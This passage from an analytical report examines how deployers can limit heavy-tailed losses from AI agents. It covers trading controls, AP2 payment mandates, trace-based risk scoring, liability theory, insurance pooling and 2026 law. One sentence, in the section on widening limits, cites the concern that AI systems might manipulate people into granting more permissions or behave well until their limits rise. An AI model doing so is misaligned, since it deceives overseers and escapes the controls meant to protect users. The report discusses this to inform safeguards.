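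Fortune (2016) describes one of these errors. A trader worried that an order to sell 400,000 shares of Anadarko Petroleum might not go through, and entered another for 150,000 without canceling the first. The price fell from over $90 to one cent in less than a second. The firm's controls would have accepted an order for 10 million shares, so they did not flag the second order.

FINRA, which supervises US brokers, still finds similar weaknesses. Its *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes firms that set limits at unreasonable levels, exclude certain types of order from price checks, or run several control systems without considering their combined effect. It recommends comparing orders with the stock's usual trading volume and regularly testing whether hard blocks, which staff cannot override, trigger when they should.

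It is hard to tell whether the rule has reduced losses from errors. Knight's failure came eight months after the final provision took effect, and the SEC fined the firm $12 million for violating the rule. But enforcement cases show only where limits failed, because an order that a limit blocks causes no loss and seldom becomes public. Citigroup's mistaken order in London is a rare exception, because investigators could see that hard limits had stopped more than half of it. A proper test would compare how many erroneous orders reached the market before and after 2011.

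There is better evidence on how the checks affect trading costs. *Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, 2021) found that the final provision slowed orders down and drove some speed-dependent strategies out of the market. Other traders then had more time to update their prices, and trading became cheaper. Mandatory checks on every order can therefore benefit the market as a whole, apart from preventing errors.

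### Trading halts

Exchanges also limit losses by pausing trading after a large price move. For single stocks, the SEC staff mention circuit breakers, which stop trading, and the "limit up-limit down" mechanism, which rejects trades outside a moving price band. Both act once an order has reached the market, whereas the market access rule is supposed to stop a mistaken order before it gets there.

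The evidence on trading halts is mixed. In the 2010 flash crash, futures prices began to recover after a five-second pause, though they might have done so without it. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall in share prices and an early close after a 7% fall. It abandoned both within days, after they had twice ended trading early. A common explanation is that the rules made the falls worse because investors rushed to sell before a halt could trap them.

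A deployer can similarly halt an agent automatically once its losses reach a threshold. How well this works depends on how fast losses grow between checks. Suppose the threshold is $10,000 and a program checks the total once an hour. If a fault doubles the loss every hour, the loss can approach $20,000 before the halt. If it doubles every 15 minutes, the loss can approach $160,000.

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. When Knight's router stopped, the firm still had to get rid of billions of dollars of unwanted positions. Anyone who halts an agent therefore needs a plan for its open positions and half-finished tasks. A halt will usually come too late to prevent a deletion that takes nine seconds.

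### Spending mandates for shopping agents

The payments industry has begun to build limits for AI agents specifically. AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google introduced in September 2025, relies on mandates, digitally signed records of what a user has authorized. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how an agent can buy something while the user is away:

1. The agent drafts a mandate that sets constraints on the purchase.
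2. The user approves and signs it on a trusted screen, which must run on ordinary code and not on a language model.
3. The agent finds a suitable product, and the merchant signs the exact contents of the order.
4. The agent signs a second mandate for that order with its own key.
5. The merchant checks the order against the user's constraints, and the company that supplies the payment credential checks the payment. Both checks must run in deterministic code, so nothing the agent writes can persuade them to make an exception.

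The constraints cover most of the kinds of limits described above. AP2's full documentation mentions a budget and a list of allowed payment instruments. PayPal adds product categories and timing. Eco, another payments company, lists permitted payees, a range for the amount, and rules on how often the agent may buy. The protocol also recommends that mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

Some gaps remain. The agent drafts the constraints, so if it misunderstands the task, the limits may be wrong. The user's approval is the only safeguard against this, and users may approve without reading closely, as Citigroup's trader did with 711 warnings. AP2 forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, which should prevent it from using the same authorization for several purchases. But this rule depends on the agent's compliance, and AP2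 treats the agent as a potential attacker. Two merchants who receive the same mandate can't see each other's sales, so the credential supplier or the payment network would have to detect the reuse. A user who signs ten mandates of $200 each has authorized $2,000, so the total needs its own limit.

AP2's specification sets out requirements but gives no data on losses. Researchers could test whether mandates work by comparing the number and size of disputed purchases with and without them. AP2's signed mandates and receipts, which are meant to serve as evidence in disputes, would make this study easier.

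### From a log of tool calls to an expected loss

Fixed limits treat all actions of the same size or kind alike. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating the expected loss from what an agent is doing and intervening only when that is worth the cost. The method starts from the trace, the log of an agent's tool calls during one task.

1. A program sorts each call into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message, changing a database, moving money or deleting.
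2. It scores how irreversible the call is, from 0 for reading to 1 for permanent deletion. Sending an e-mail scores 0.8 and a completed financial transaction 0.9.
3. It scores the call on four other features: how much it affects, how uncertain the agent is, when in the task it occurs, and how clearly the log would show that the agent caused any harm. It multiplies a weighted sum of these by the irreversibility score.
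4. It combines the calls into a trace risk R, which is 60% of the average score plus 40% of the average among the riskiest fifth of calls. One dangerous call can therefore dominate a long and otherwise harmless task.
5. It converts R into a probability of failure, 1/(1 + e^(−(aR + b))). With the default values a = 6 and b = −3, this is 4.7% when R is 0 and 50% when R is 0.5.
6. It estimates the size of a loss from the task and the customer's assets, which average $2,000 for customers who mostly look things up and $250,000 for financial operations. It then applies the insurance deductible and limit, and multiplies by the probability of failure and a discount for doubtful causation.

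In one example, an agent repairs a program and then changes a company's live database without a trial run. Eight of its ten actions are harmless reads or tests. The database change raises the estimated probability of failure to about 22%, and with $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. Xu and colleagues suggest an alert when the probability is above 15% and the current action has an irreversibility score above 0.5. This rule would stop the agent just before the change. But for the component weighted at 40%, their calculation uses only the riskiest action, while their general formula averages the riskiest fifth. Using the general formula would give about 13% and no alert.

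The rule for intervening is that a person should review an action, or the system should run it in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), if doing so is expected to reduce losses by at least the extra cost. Xu and colleagues assume that a review costs $80 for coding and $220 for financial work. In the database example, an $80 review would pay for itself by preventing 1.3% of the expected loss.

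They tested the rule on 1,000 real coding-agent traces from the SWE-smith collection, assigning each trace to one of four customer types. The average loss in the worst 50 traces (the expected shortfall at the 5% level) fell by 72%.

| Policy | Traces with an intervention | Expected shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 0% | about $11,000 |
| Intervene whenever the agent uses a dangerous type of tool | 25.7% | $5,018 |
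| Follow the recommendations of a panel of AI models | 51.3% | about $3,100 |
| Intervene when the expected saving exceeds the cost | 18.8% | $3,069 |

The dollar figures come from rules that Xu and colleagues wrote, not from insurance claims or recorded losses. The rules assign a loss to each trace and assume how much of it a review would prevent. The 72% therefore shows that the method concentrates reviews on the traces with the largest assigned losses, but not that reviewers would have caught the errors. The insurance limit also caps the assigned losses, so the test provides little information about extreme losses.

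Two checks give the method some support. Experts who reviewed 300 of the traces accepted 295 of the proposed labels unchanged. This suggests that the rules are reasonable, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not validate the amounts. They also tested a version of the risk score on 5,000 coding tasks. The score ranked a task the agent had failed above one it had completed successfully about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 68% for a neural network trained on the same logs.

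The scoring may miss some disclosures because it gives reading a score of zero, and an exposure of private data or secrets can begin with an agent reading a file it didn't need. Such exposures occurred in 93% of the 10,037 cyber incidents that Xu and colleagues used to check their loss categories.

The pricing results come mainly from a simulated portfolio of 25,000 tasks. Charging every customer the same premium missed the expected loss by $17,700 on average, while using the trace and the customer's details reduced the error to $569. The flat premium overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and undercharged some financial customers by up to $55,000. On the real traces, Xu and colleagues left one type of customer out of the calibration and then priced it. The new method reduced the error by 69% to 99.6%, with the smallest improvement for financial customers, who had only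 41 traces. The researchers measured all these errors against losses produced by their own rules or simulation.

Only interventions, not better pricing, reduced losses. Even with better pricing, the simulated insurer was not safe. Premiums covered claims and administrative costs in 1.7% of simulated periods when the pricing formula left out the tail, and in 23.8% when the premium included 0.3 times the expected shortfall.

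### When the gains are heavy-tailed too

The strongest reason to avoid caps is that the best outcomes may matter as much as the worst. The finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder found that about 4% of the companies listed in the US since 1926 account for the stock market's entire net gain over Treasury bills, so an investor who missed them would have done no better than holding Treasury bills. An agent that looks for investments, customers or research ideas may face similar odds, with most attempts earning little and a few paying for the rest.

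The capped-loss formula applies equally to gains. Suppose an agent funds projects at $1,000 each, and the payoffs follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1 and a mean of $1,500, so the expected profit is $500 per project. Now suppose a rule makes the agent sell its share in any project once that share is worth $15,000. The rule affects fewer than 1% of projects, but it reduces the expected payoff by 57% to about $650, which turns the expected profit into a loss of about $350 per project.

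Such costs are also easy to overlook. When a limit prevents a gain of $1 million, there may be no record of the opportunity, whereas everyone can see the mistake if a deployer removes the limit and the agent loses $1 million. A deployer who learns only from visible losses will tend to set limits too tight.

But the rule in this example limits gains, and the deployer does not need it to limit losses. Each project can lose at most the $1,000 the agent invested, however much it might earn. The same is true of shares bought without borrowing. In such cases, the deployer can cap the loss by fixing the amount at stake, without limiting the gain. Bessembinder's finding is an argument against selling the winners early or holding only a few stocks, but not against a ban on leverage.

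It is harder to limit large losses without also limiting large gains when a large gain requires a large commitment. A cap on contract values would block both the worst contracts and the best ones. However, the agent can be allowed to exceed the cap if a person approves. If contract values follow a Pareto distribution with a mean of $10,000 and α = 1.5, only one in 164 exceeds $100,000. Reviewing each of those at $220 would add about $1.30 to the average cost of a contract. The cost is higher if opportunities disappear while the agent waits or if reviewers reject good contracts because they fear blame.

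A reliable limit can also make larger gains possible. The Agentic Risk Standard is a proposed system of escrow, collateral and insurance for agents' transactions. Lichtenberg reports that the researchers who proposed it argue that users who cannot bound their losses will sensibly give agents only low-risk tasks. If they are right, a deployer who trusts the limit may delegate more valuable work than one who has no limit.

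### How much evidence a wider limit needs

A deployer can start with a tight limit and loosen it as the agent builds a record. But if every loss stops at $1,000, the record shows how often losses reached that amount, but not how large they would have become without the limit.

The deployer can still calculate a worst case. Raising the cap from c to C adds at most C − c to any loss that would have reached the old cap, and nothing to the others. The expected loss per action therefore rises by at most (C − c) · P(X > c), where X is the loss from one action, whatever the shape of the tail. If none of n independent actions has reached the old cap, the deployer can be 95% confident that P(X > c) is below about 3/n. To keep the added expected loss below b dollars per action, the deployer needs

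n ≥ 3(C − c)/b

Suppose the deployer wants to raise the cap from $1,000 to $10,000 and will accept an added expected loss of $1 per action. The deployer first needs to observe 27,000 actions without a loss that reaches the old cap, or about 42,700 if one loss has reached it. Going from $10,000 to $100,000 on the same terms takes 270,000 actions without such a loss, so each tenfold increase in the cap requires ten times as many actions as the last. Fewer are needed if larger actions also earn more and so justify a higher b.

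Assuming a power law reduces the number of clean actions needed to raise the cap, because most losses that exceed the old cap would not reach the new one. If α is at least 1.1, about 6,200 clean actions are enough for the first increase instead of 27,000. But data from below the cap cannot confirm that the power law continues above it.

Blocked attempts provide additional evidence. If an agent tries to pay $50,000 under a $1,000 limit, the deployer learns about a large error without losing the money, provided someone records the attempt. The deployer can also let the agent propose actions under the wider limit without carrying them out, then check how many would have been mistakes.

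A clean record is useful only if the conditions that produced it continue. A higher spending limit may give the agent access to new suppliers or more complicated contracts and make it more attractive to attackers. The recorded actions also have to be reasonably independent. If 1,000 copies of a model each make 27 payments on the same afternoon, those 27,000 payments are little evidence of what happens after a bad software update. Stix and colleagues add that future AI systems might manipulate poorly informed people into granting them more permissions. A system capable of that could also behave well until its limit rises.

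FINRA recommends that brokers document and approve each temporary increase in a limit and then restore the original limit, and it has found firms that did not ensure this. For agents, a change of model is another reason to return to the lower limit. Xu and colleagues recommend reassessing insurance coverage after a major model upgrade because failure rates can change substantially. Frequent model changes make large limits hard to justify from experience alone. An agent that makes 100 payments a day needs nine months to complete the 27,000 required for the first increase, so a deployer who changes models every six months would never collect enough evidence unless some of the old model's record also applies to the new one.

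## Liability and insurance for rare, very large losses

A deployer decides how tightly to limit an agent by comparing the cost of the limit with the losses it would suffer without it. Losses to customers and strangers affect this choice only if the deployer has to pay for them, and one purpose of liability law is to make it pay. A party that bears the full expected cost of a risk it controls has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and to give up activities that do more harm than good. Heavy tails weaken this incentive, because much of the expected harm can come from losses larger than the responsible firm is worth.

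### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how such a party behaves. An injurer spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that causes harm L. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)L. But an injurer whose assets y are smaller than L can lose only y. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, and therefore takes too little care. Such injurers also take up too many risky activities. In one of Shavell's examples, an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

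Shavell assumed that every accident causes the same harm. When harm is heavy-tailed, a firm can have enough money to pay for almost every accident and still escape most of the expected cost. Suppose the harm from an agent's serious errors follows a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1 and a minimum of $100,000. The expected harm per error is then $1.1 million. A firm with $10 million in assets bears only about $470,000 of that by the capped-loss formula, even though only one error in 158 causes more than $10 million in harm.

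The table shows what share of the expected harm firms of different sizes bear, for three distributions with the same mean of $1.1 million.

| Firm's assets | Exponential | Pareto, α = 1.5 | Pareto, α = 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | 60% | 60% | 28% |
| $10 million | 99.99% | 87% | 43% |
| $100 million | practically 100% | 96% | 54% |
| $1 billion | practically 100% | 99% | 64% |

The problem mostly concerns small firms if α is 1.5, but if α is 1.1, even a firm worth $1 billion has no financial reason to consider more than a third of the harm it expects to cause.

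### Strict liability or negligence

A firm under strict liability pays whenever its agent causes harm, while a firm under negligence pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell found that negligence gives a judgment-proof firm a stronger reason to be careful, because proper care removes its liability entirely, whereas under strict liability care only makes an accident less likely.

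Suppose a safeguard costs $60,000 a year and lowers the annual chance of a serious error from 20% to 10%. With α = 1.1, it prevents $110,000 of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying. Under strict liability, however, it saves a firm with $10 million in assets only $47,000 a year, so the firm doesn't buy it. Under negligence, the same firm expects to pay $94,000 a year in damages without the safeguard and nothing with it, so it buys the safeguard. A firm would need assets of about $102 million to have a reason to buy the safeguard under strict liability, but only about $930,000 under negligence.

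Later work disputes how general this result is. Shavell treated care as effort, which leaves the injurer's assets intact. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that if care costs money, strict liability leads to more care than negligence. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, also find that negligence can produce less care. In the example above, the safeguard costs too little relative to the firm's assets for this to matter, but it could matter for a startup.

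Negligence has two other weaknesses. The court has to know what proper care is, and few settled standards exist for AI agents. Victims also bear any harm that occurs despite proper care, so negligence does not discourage activities that are too dangerous even when done carefully. Suppose the agent earns $100,000 a year before the cost of the safeguard. Under negligence, the firm buys the safeguard, keeps $40,000 and leaves others with $110,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, a firm that could pay for all the harm would shut the agent down. The firm with $10 million would run it without the safeguard and expect a profit of $6,000, while the expected harm would be $220,000. Strict liability therefore works best for firms that can pay, so its supporters usually combine it with rules on insurance or capital.

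### Compulsory insurance and minimum capital

Judgment-proof firms have little reason to insure voluntarily, because part of the premium covers losses they would never have to pay. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 in assets who buys $100,000 of coverage spends 70% of the premium on such losses. The share is 57% for the firm with $10 million in assets and losses with α = 1.1. In Shavell's model, firms that are indifferent to risk buy no coverage, and risk-averse firms buy it only if their assets are above a critical level.

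The law can require liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that this tends to strengthen the incentive to be careful if insurers can observe how careful each customer is, because they can then charge careless customers more. If insurers can't observe care, the requirement weakens that incentive, because the insurer pays for the harm that careless customers cause.

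AI agents might be easier to observe than most risks. An insurer can inspect an agent's permissions, test its behavior and read its logs, and the pricing method of Xu and colleagues relies on such logs. But the customer may change the model or its permissions the day after the inspection. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend repeated testing and monitoring while a policy is in force.

The size of the required policy also matters. Suppose the firm with $10 million must buy $50 million of liability coverage, at a premium that fully reflects the risk. With α = 1.1, it bears 52% of the expected harm instead of 43%.

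A minimum capital rule requires a firm to have its own money at stake, which keeps out firms that would enter only because they could not pay for the harm they cause. But Shavell points out that it also excludes some firms whose activity would do more good than harm. This objection is much stronger when the tail is very heavy. In the table's example, a firm would need $16 million to bear 90% of the expected harm if α is 1.5, but about $390 trillion, roughly three times the world's annual economic output, if α is 1.1. Real losses have some upper bound, so the second figure is not a forecast, but it shows that no practical capital requirement could solve the problem at that tail index.

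### Punitive damages for near misses

In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that ordinary damages can make firms bear insurable risks, but not the risk of catastrophes so large that no court could enforce the award. He therefore proposes that courts charge firms before such a catastrophe happens, by adding punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal a risk of one. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* describes the goal as making AI companies expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause.

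Adding a surcharge to damages can work well when losses follow a single power law. For the firm with $10 million, adding about $635,000 (about 3.4 times the median loss) to the damages for every serious error would raise its expected payment from $470,000 to the full $1.1 million.

The sums are much larger if catastrophes are separate from everyday errors. Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm, which averages $100 million a year. If the same flaw has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million near miss, each near miss has to cost the company an extra $5 billion to match that average. That is 1,000 times the compensation, and few companies could pay it. In the United States, it would also conflict with a 2003 Supreme Court ruling that punitive damages should seldom exceed nine times the compensation.

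Another objection is that a company might learn to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil accepts this danger and responds that the size of the award should depend heavily on how closely the risk of the near miss is correlated with the risk of the catastrophe. A company would then pay most for near misses whose prevention also makes the catastrophe less likely. Estimating that correlation would be difficult, since nobody would have observed the catastrophe. In a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil also concedes that the method has trouble with catastrophes that are unlikely to give any warning.

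Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk by Weil describes a plan that combines punitive damages with strict liability and insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities.

### Public backstops

Governments can promise in advance to cover losses above a certain level. The main precedent is the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for nuclear accidents in the United States. According to Trout and colleagues, private insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest.

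Supporters argue that governments will rescue victims and important industries after a disaster anyway, and that governments that commit beforehand can demand safety measures and premiums. Trout and colleagues add that Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest surplus. The surplus is weak evidence that the price was right, since an accident large enough to reach the losses the government covers may happen less than once a century.

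The main objection to a government backstop is that a cheap guarantee encourages the risk it covers. Trout and colleagues describe the US terrorism insurance program, created after the attacks of September 11, 2001, as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it made insured parties less careful. A backstop for AI could have the same effect. With a low α, most of the expected loss would fall in the government's layer.

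### Who pays under each remedy

| Remedy | Model developer | Deployer | Users and other victims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict liability for deployers | Nothing, unless the deployer can recover money from it | All harm, up to its assets | The rest |
| Negligence | Harm from its own carelessness | Harm from its own carelessness | Harm despite proper care, and whatever a careless firm can't pay |
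| Compulsory insurance for deployers | Nothing directly | Premiums and the deductible | Harm beyond the policy limit and the deployer's assets |
| Minimum capital or escrow | Nothing, unless the rule covers it | Harm up to at least the amount set aside | Harm beyond what the deployer can pay |
| Punitive damages | A surcharge on near misses that its model caused | A surcharge on near misses that it caused | Extra money after a near miss, but little after a catastrophe |
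| Public backstop | Premiums and a share of the industry's layer | Premiums, if the scheme includes deployers | The top layer, as taxpayers |

Strict liability for deployers encourages them to restrict credentials and spending, but they can't repair the model. Developers can, but they don't decide whether a customer gives the agent access to a live database, so strict liability for developers has a weakness too. Contracts can shift some of the cost. Xu and colleagues note that Microsoft and other suppliers already promise to cover some claims against customers who use generative AI. Such a promise is limited by the supplier's assets and any cap in the contract.

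Trout and colleagues suggest making one party exclusively liable for certain catastrophes. Victims would then know whom to sue, and insurers would not have to cover the same accident for several companies. The liable party could still recover money from the other companies by contract.

### When pooling fails

Insurance normally works because an average of many independent losses is more predictable than a single loss. For very heavy tails, this can reverse. By the principle of the single big jump, the average of n independent Pareto losses exceeds a high level t mainly when one of them exceeds nt:

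P(average > t) ≈ n · P(X > nt) = n^(1−α) · P(X > t)

With 100 policyholders and α = 1.5, the average loss is a tenth as likely as a single loss to exceed a high level. With α = 1.1, it is 63% as likely, so pooling helps very little. With α = 0.8, it is 2.5 times as likely, so an insurer that took 1% of each of 100 such risks would be worse off than one that took a single risk in full.

Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, in *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk*, raised this problem for banks' operational losses. Chen (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proves the stronger result that the average of independent Pareto losses with an infinite mean is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given level above the minimum. Everyone who prefers smaller losses should therefore prefer not to pool such losses. Chen and Wang describe a market model in which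 insurers with these risks may swap them but never share them. If the mean is finite and the insurers judge risk by expected shortfall, they do share.

Several estimates described earlier put α below 1. Chen and Wang list others, including 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and 0.65 for the size of detected fraud in firms. By contrast, the standard Swiss solvency test for insurers uses values between 1 and 2 for most major damage claims.

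Ibragimov and Walden study diversification when losses can be very large but have an upper bound. Suppose α is 0.8 and no loss can exceed $10 billion. A single $10 billion loss raises the average loss per policy by $100 million in a pool of 100 policies, but by only $1 million in a pool of 10,000. Pooling therefore works with enough independent policyholders, but it may take thousands.

Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden show in *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets* that insurers may refuse to cover catastrophes even when the market has enough capacity to share the risk. Sharing it among only a few insurers can be worse for them than not sharing it at all, so no insurer wants to be among the first to join a pool. The paper suggests that a central agency might help by coordinating the insurers.

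An insurer can avoid much of the problem by limiting what each policy pays. If no policy pays more than $1 million, a few hundred independent policies are enough to make the average payout fairly predictable. But losses above the limit fall on the deployer and, once its money runs out, on the victims.

### Losses with a shared cause

Pooling can also fail when individual losses are small, if they have a common cause. Suppose each of n policies has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

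σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ²

As n grows, the first term disappears and ρσ² remains, however many policies the insurer sells.

*The Unholy Trinity* (Kousky and Cooke, 2009), a study of natural disaster insurance, calculates how much this adds to premiums. In its example, an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% annual chance of a claim, and wants at most a 0.5% chance of insolvency. The last column below extends the calculation to an unlimited number of policies.

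| Correlation between policies | Premium as a multiple of expected loss, 10,000 policies | Unlimited policies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.26 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 1.85 | 1.81 |
| 0.01 | 3.58 | 3.56 |

A correlation of 0.01 between two policyholders' losses would be almost impossible to notice, but it nearly triples the required premium. At that price, no homeowner in Kousky and Cooke's model would find insurance worth buying.

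The calculation assumes that total claims follow a bell curve, which may be badly wrong for a fault in a widely used AI model. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a faulty update causes a claim on 10% of the policies. The correlation between claims is about 0.01, but the required premium is about 11 times the expected loss. If the fault instead affects every policy but occurs only once in 10,000 years, the correlation is still about 0.01, but the premium is only 1.25 times the expected loss, because an insurer that accepts a 0.5% chance of insolvency doesn't have to hold enough capital for such a rare event. An insurer therefore needs to know how many customers one fault could affect and how often, and it can't learn either from a correlation estimated in ordinary years. With AI agents, one fault could affect many customers because a few model providers serve most of the market.

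### The insurance market in 2025 and 2026

Most insurance coverage for AI agents' errors is unintended. Trout and colleagues (July 2026) report that, as of March, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent coverage", which comes from older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it, such as those for cyber incidents or professional mistakes. Insurers did not consider agents when they set the premiums for these policies.

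Many insurers are now closing this gap by refusing coverage. Since January 2026, standard wording from the Insurance Services Office has let US insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions. Regulators have approved over 80% of such forms. The standard wording defines generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content, so the exclusion applies to an agent that moves money as well as a chatbot that writes text.

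A few insurers sell coverage written specifically for AI. Some add it to an existing policy, usually with a lower limit, while others sell separate policies that cover invented answers, data leaks or copyright claims. The highest limits are about $50 million. Trout and colleagues describe this coverage as expensive, scarce and often narrow, with limits 10 to 100 times too low for the largest companies. Businesses seem to want more of it. In a survey Trout and colleagues cite, over 90% of business leaders wanted insurance for generative AI, and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it.

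The wording of a policy can matter as much as its limit. Suppose the deployer of the earlier agent, which overpays by $500 on each of 2,000 orders, has a policy with a deductible of $10,000 per loss. The insurer pays nothing if each overpayment is a separate loss, but $990,000 if they all count as one. Trout and colleagues recommend that policies specify which errors belong together, for example whether similar mistakes caused by one faulty data set count as a single loss. After the attacks of September 11, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two.

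They also recommend that ordinary policies exclude losses caused by faults in the underlying AI model. This protects insurers from thousands of simultaneous claims, but leaves deployers without coverage for the faults they can do least about. The exclusion may also be hard to enforce, because an investigator would have to determine whether the model or the deployer's own software caused the error, which is often impossible without detailed logs.

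Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited coverage for AI catastrophes that cost less than $50 billion and almost none above that. They base this threshold on a judgment about how much insurers can afford, not on a loss distribution. The share of the expected loss left uncovered depends heavily on the tail. Suppose AI catastrophes cost at least $1 billion each and private insurers pay the first $50 billion of each loss. If α is 1.5, they would cover 91% of the expected loss. If α is 1.1, they would cover only 39%.

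For the largest risks, they suggest a public backstop, special liability rules and two other sources of money:

- In a mutual, leading AI companies would insure one another. The US nuclear industry has such a mutual, and Trout and colleagues credit it, together with an industry inspection body founded after the Three Mile Island accident, with improving safety. But there are only a few leading AI companies, so a mutual would pool few independent risks. Its main benefit would be that each company has a reason to monitor the others.
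- Catastrophe bonds pay investors high interest, but the investors lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. The money is set aside in advance, so it is certain to be there. That also makes the bonds expensive, and they supply only about 0.5% of coverage in the cyber market.

The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from a larger market for AI insurance. The company estimates that inadequate insurance could cost the United States about $200 billion in economic output over a decade. It assumed that insurance would change the country's score on an AI-readiness index, then scaled an International Monetary Fund forecast in proportion. The estimate therefore provides little independent evidence of what insurance is worth. The report's descriptions of exclusions and policy limits are easier to check, and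 they include facts unflattering to insurers.

### The Agentic Risk Standard

Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, propose rules for handling money when a user hires an agent. If the user risks only the fee, as with a slide presentation, the fee goes into escrow. A third party holds it and releases it once an evaluator confirms that the work meets the agreed terms. If the agent needs the user's money to do the job, an underwriter can insure that money:

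1. The company providing the agent requests the money, and the underwriter sets a premium and the amount of collateral the company must deposit. In one example, an agent that converts $10 into another currency needs a premium of $0.20 and collateral of $1.
2. The user pays the premium, and the company deposits the collateral. If the company refuses, the user can cancel or go ahead without coverage.
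3. The agent receives the money, carries out the task and submits evidence, such as a bank receipt.
4. If the task fails in a way the contract covers, the company can lose its collateral, and the underwriter pays the user's claim up to the limit.

The agent's provider therefore pays the first part of a covered loss, the underwriter pays the next part up to the policy limit, and the user bears anything above that. The developer of the underlying model pays nothing unless it also provides the agent.

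Hua and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation of 5,000 transactions, with an average failure rate of 15%. The premium was the underwriter's expected payout plus a margin.

| Margin | Users who bought coverage | Reduction in users' losses | Underwriter's final balance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45% | 61% | −$1,412 |
| 10% | – | – | $3,419 |
| 100% | 13% | 24% | positive |

The conclusion that an underwriter needs a margin to survive is sound, because an underwriter without a margin or capital has nothing to cover higher-than-expected payouts. But the simulation adds little support for it. Under its rules, a premium without a margin equals the expected payout exactly, so the deficit of $1,412 was bad luck, and another run might have ended with a surplus.

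The reductions in users' losses are also overstated, because they leave out premiums and assume that the underwriter pays every claim even after it runs out of money. Users' losses fell most, by up to 91%, when the underwriter greatly underestimated the risk and sold coverage too cheaply. In the most extreme of these cases, the underwriter ended $67,483 in debt, so in practice some users would not have been paid.

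The simulation also provides little evidence about heavy-tailed losses. The largest 1% of its lognormally distributed transactions account for only about 13% of total value, whereas the largest 1% of losses in the wider lognormal fitted to occupational fraud account for about two-thirds of the total. Failures in the simulation are independent, and no user can lose more than they gave the agent. A faulty model that caused thousands of failures on the same day would test the underwriter much more severely.

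### The law in December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products and explicitly covers software, so the developer of an AI system can be liable without having been careless. A company that substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer. If a defect is too technically complex to prove, a court may presume it under certain conditions. The old rules let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from identical products at €70 million or more. The directive removes that option, and such a cap would have mattered most for the largest losses.

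However, the directive covers few of the losses that agents have caused so far. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. The directive excludes data used for professional purposes, so it would not cover a case like the deletion of PocketOS's database. It also excludes purely financial losses, such as a mistaken payment.

Victims of such losses have to rely on contracts and national law, which often requires proof of fault. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused the AI system's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

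California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it or that someone else was also at fault. The law does not make anyone strictly liable or set how a developer and a deployer should share the cost.

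Court decisions provide only partial guidance. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for a refund policy its chatbot had invented and awarded the customer about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. However, the chatbot had only given information, and the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

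In an earlier Singapore case, a trading program owned by B2C2 sold cryptocurrency in 2017 at about 250 times the market price after a fault on the exchange Quoine, which then reversed the trades. B2C2 sued, and in 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled that Quoine had broken its contract by reversing them. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court examined what the programmer knew when writing the program, because the program only followed fixed rules. This approach would be harder to apply to an AI agent, because its developer may not be able to predict what it will do. No court appears to have decided yet who is liable when such an agent makes a payment, places an order or deletes data by mistake.

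## Reward design when the worst outcomes are rare

Liability gives a deployer a reason to avoid large losses, but an agent's behavior depends on how a developer trained it and which version the deployer chose. Developers usually train a model toward actions that earned a high average reward, and deployers usually keep the version with the best average result in a trial. If the worst outcomes are rare, a policy (a rule for choosing actions) can have the best average over a practical number of trials and still lose money in the long run.

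### A losing policy that usually ranks first

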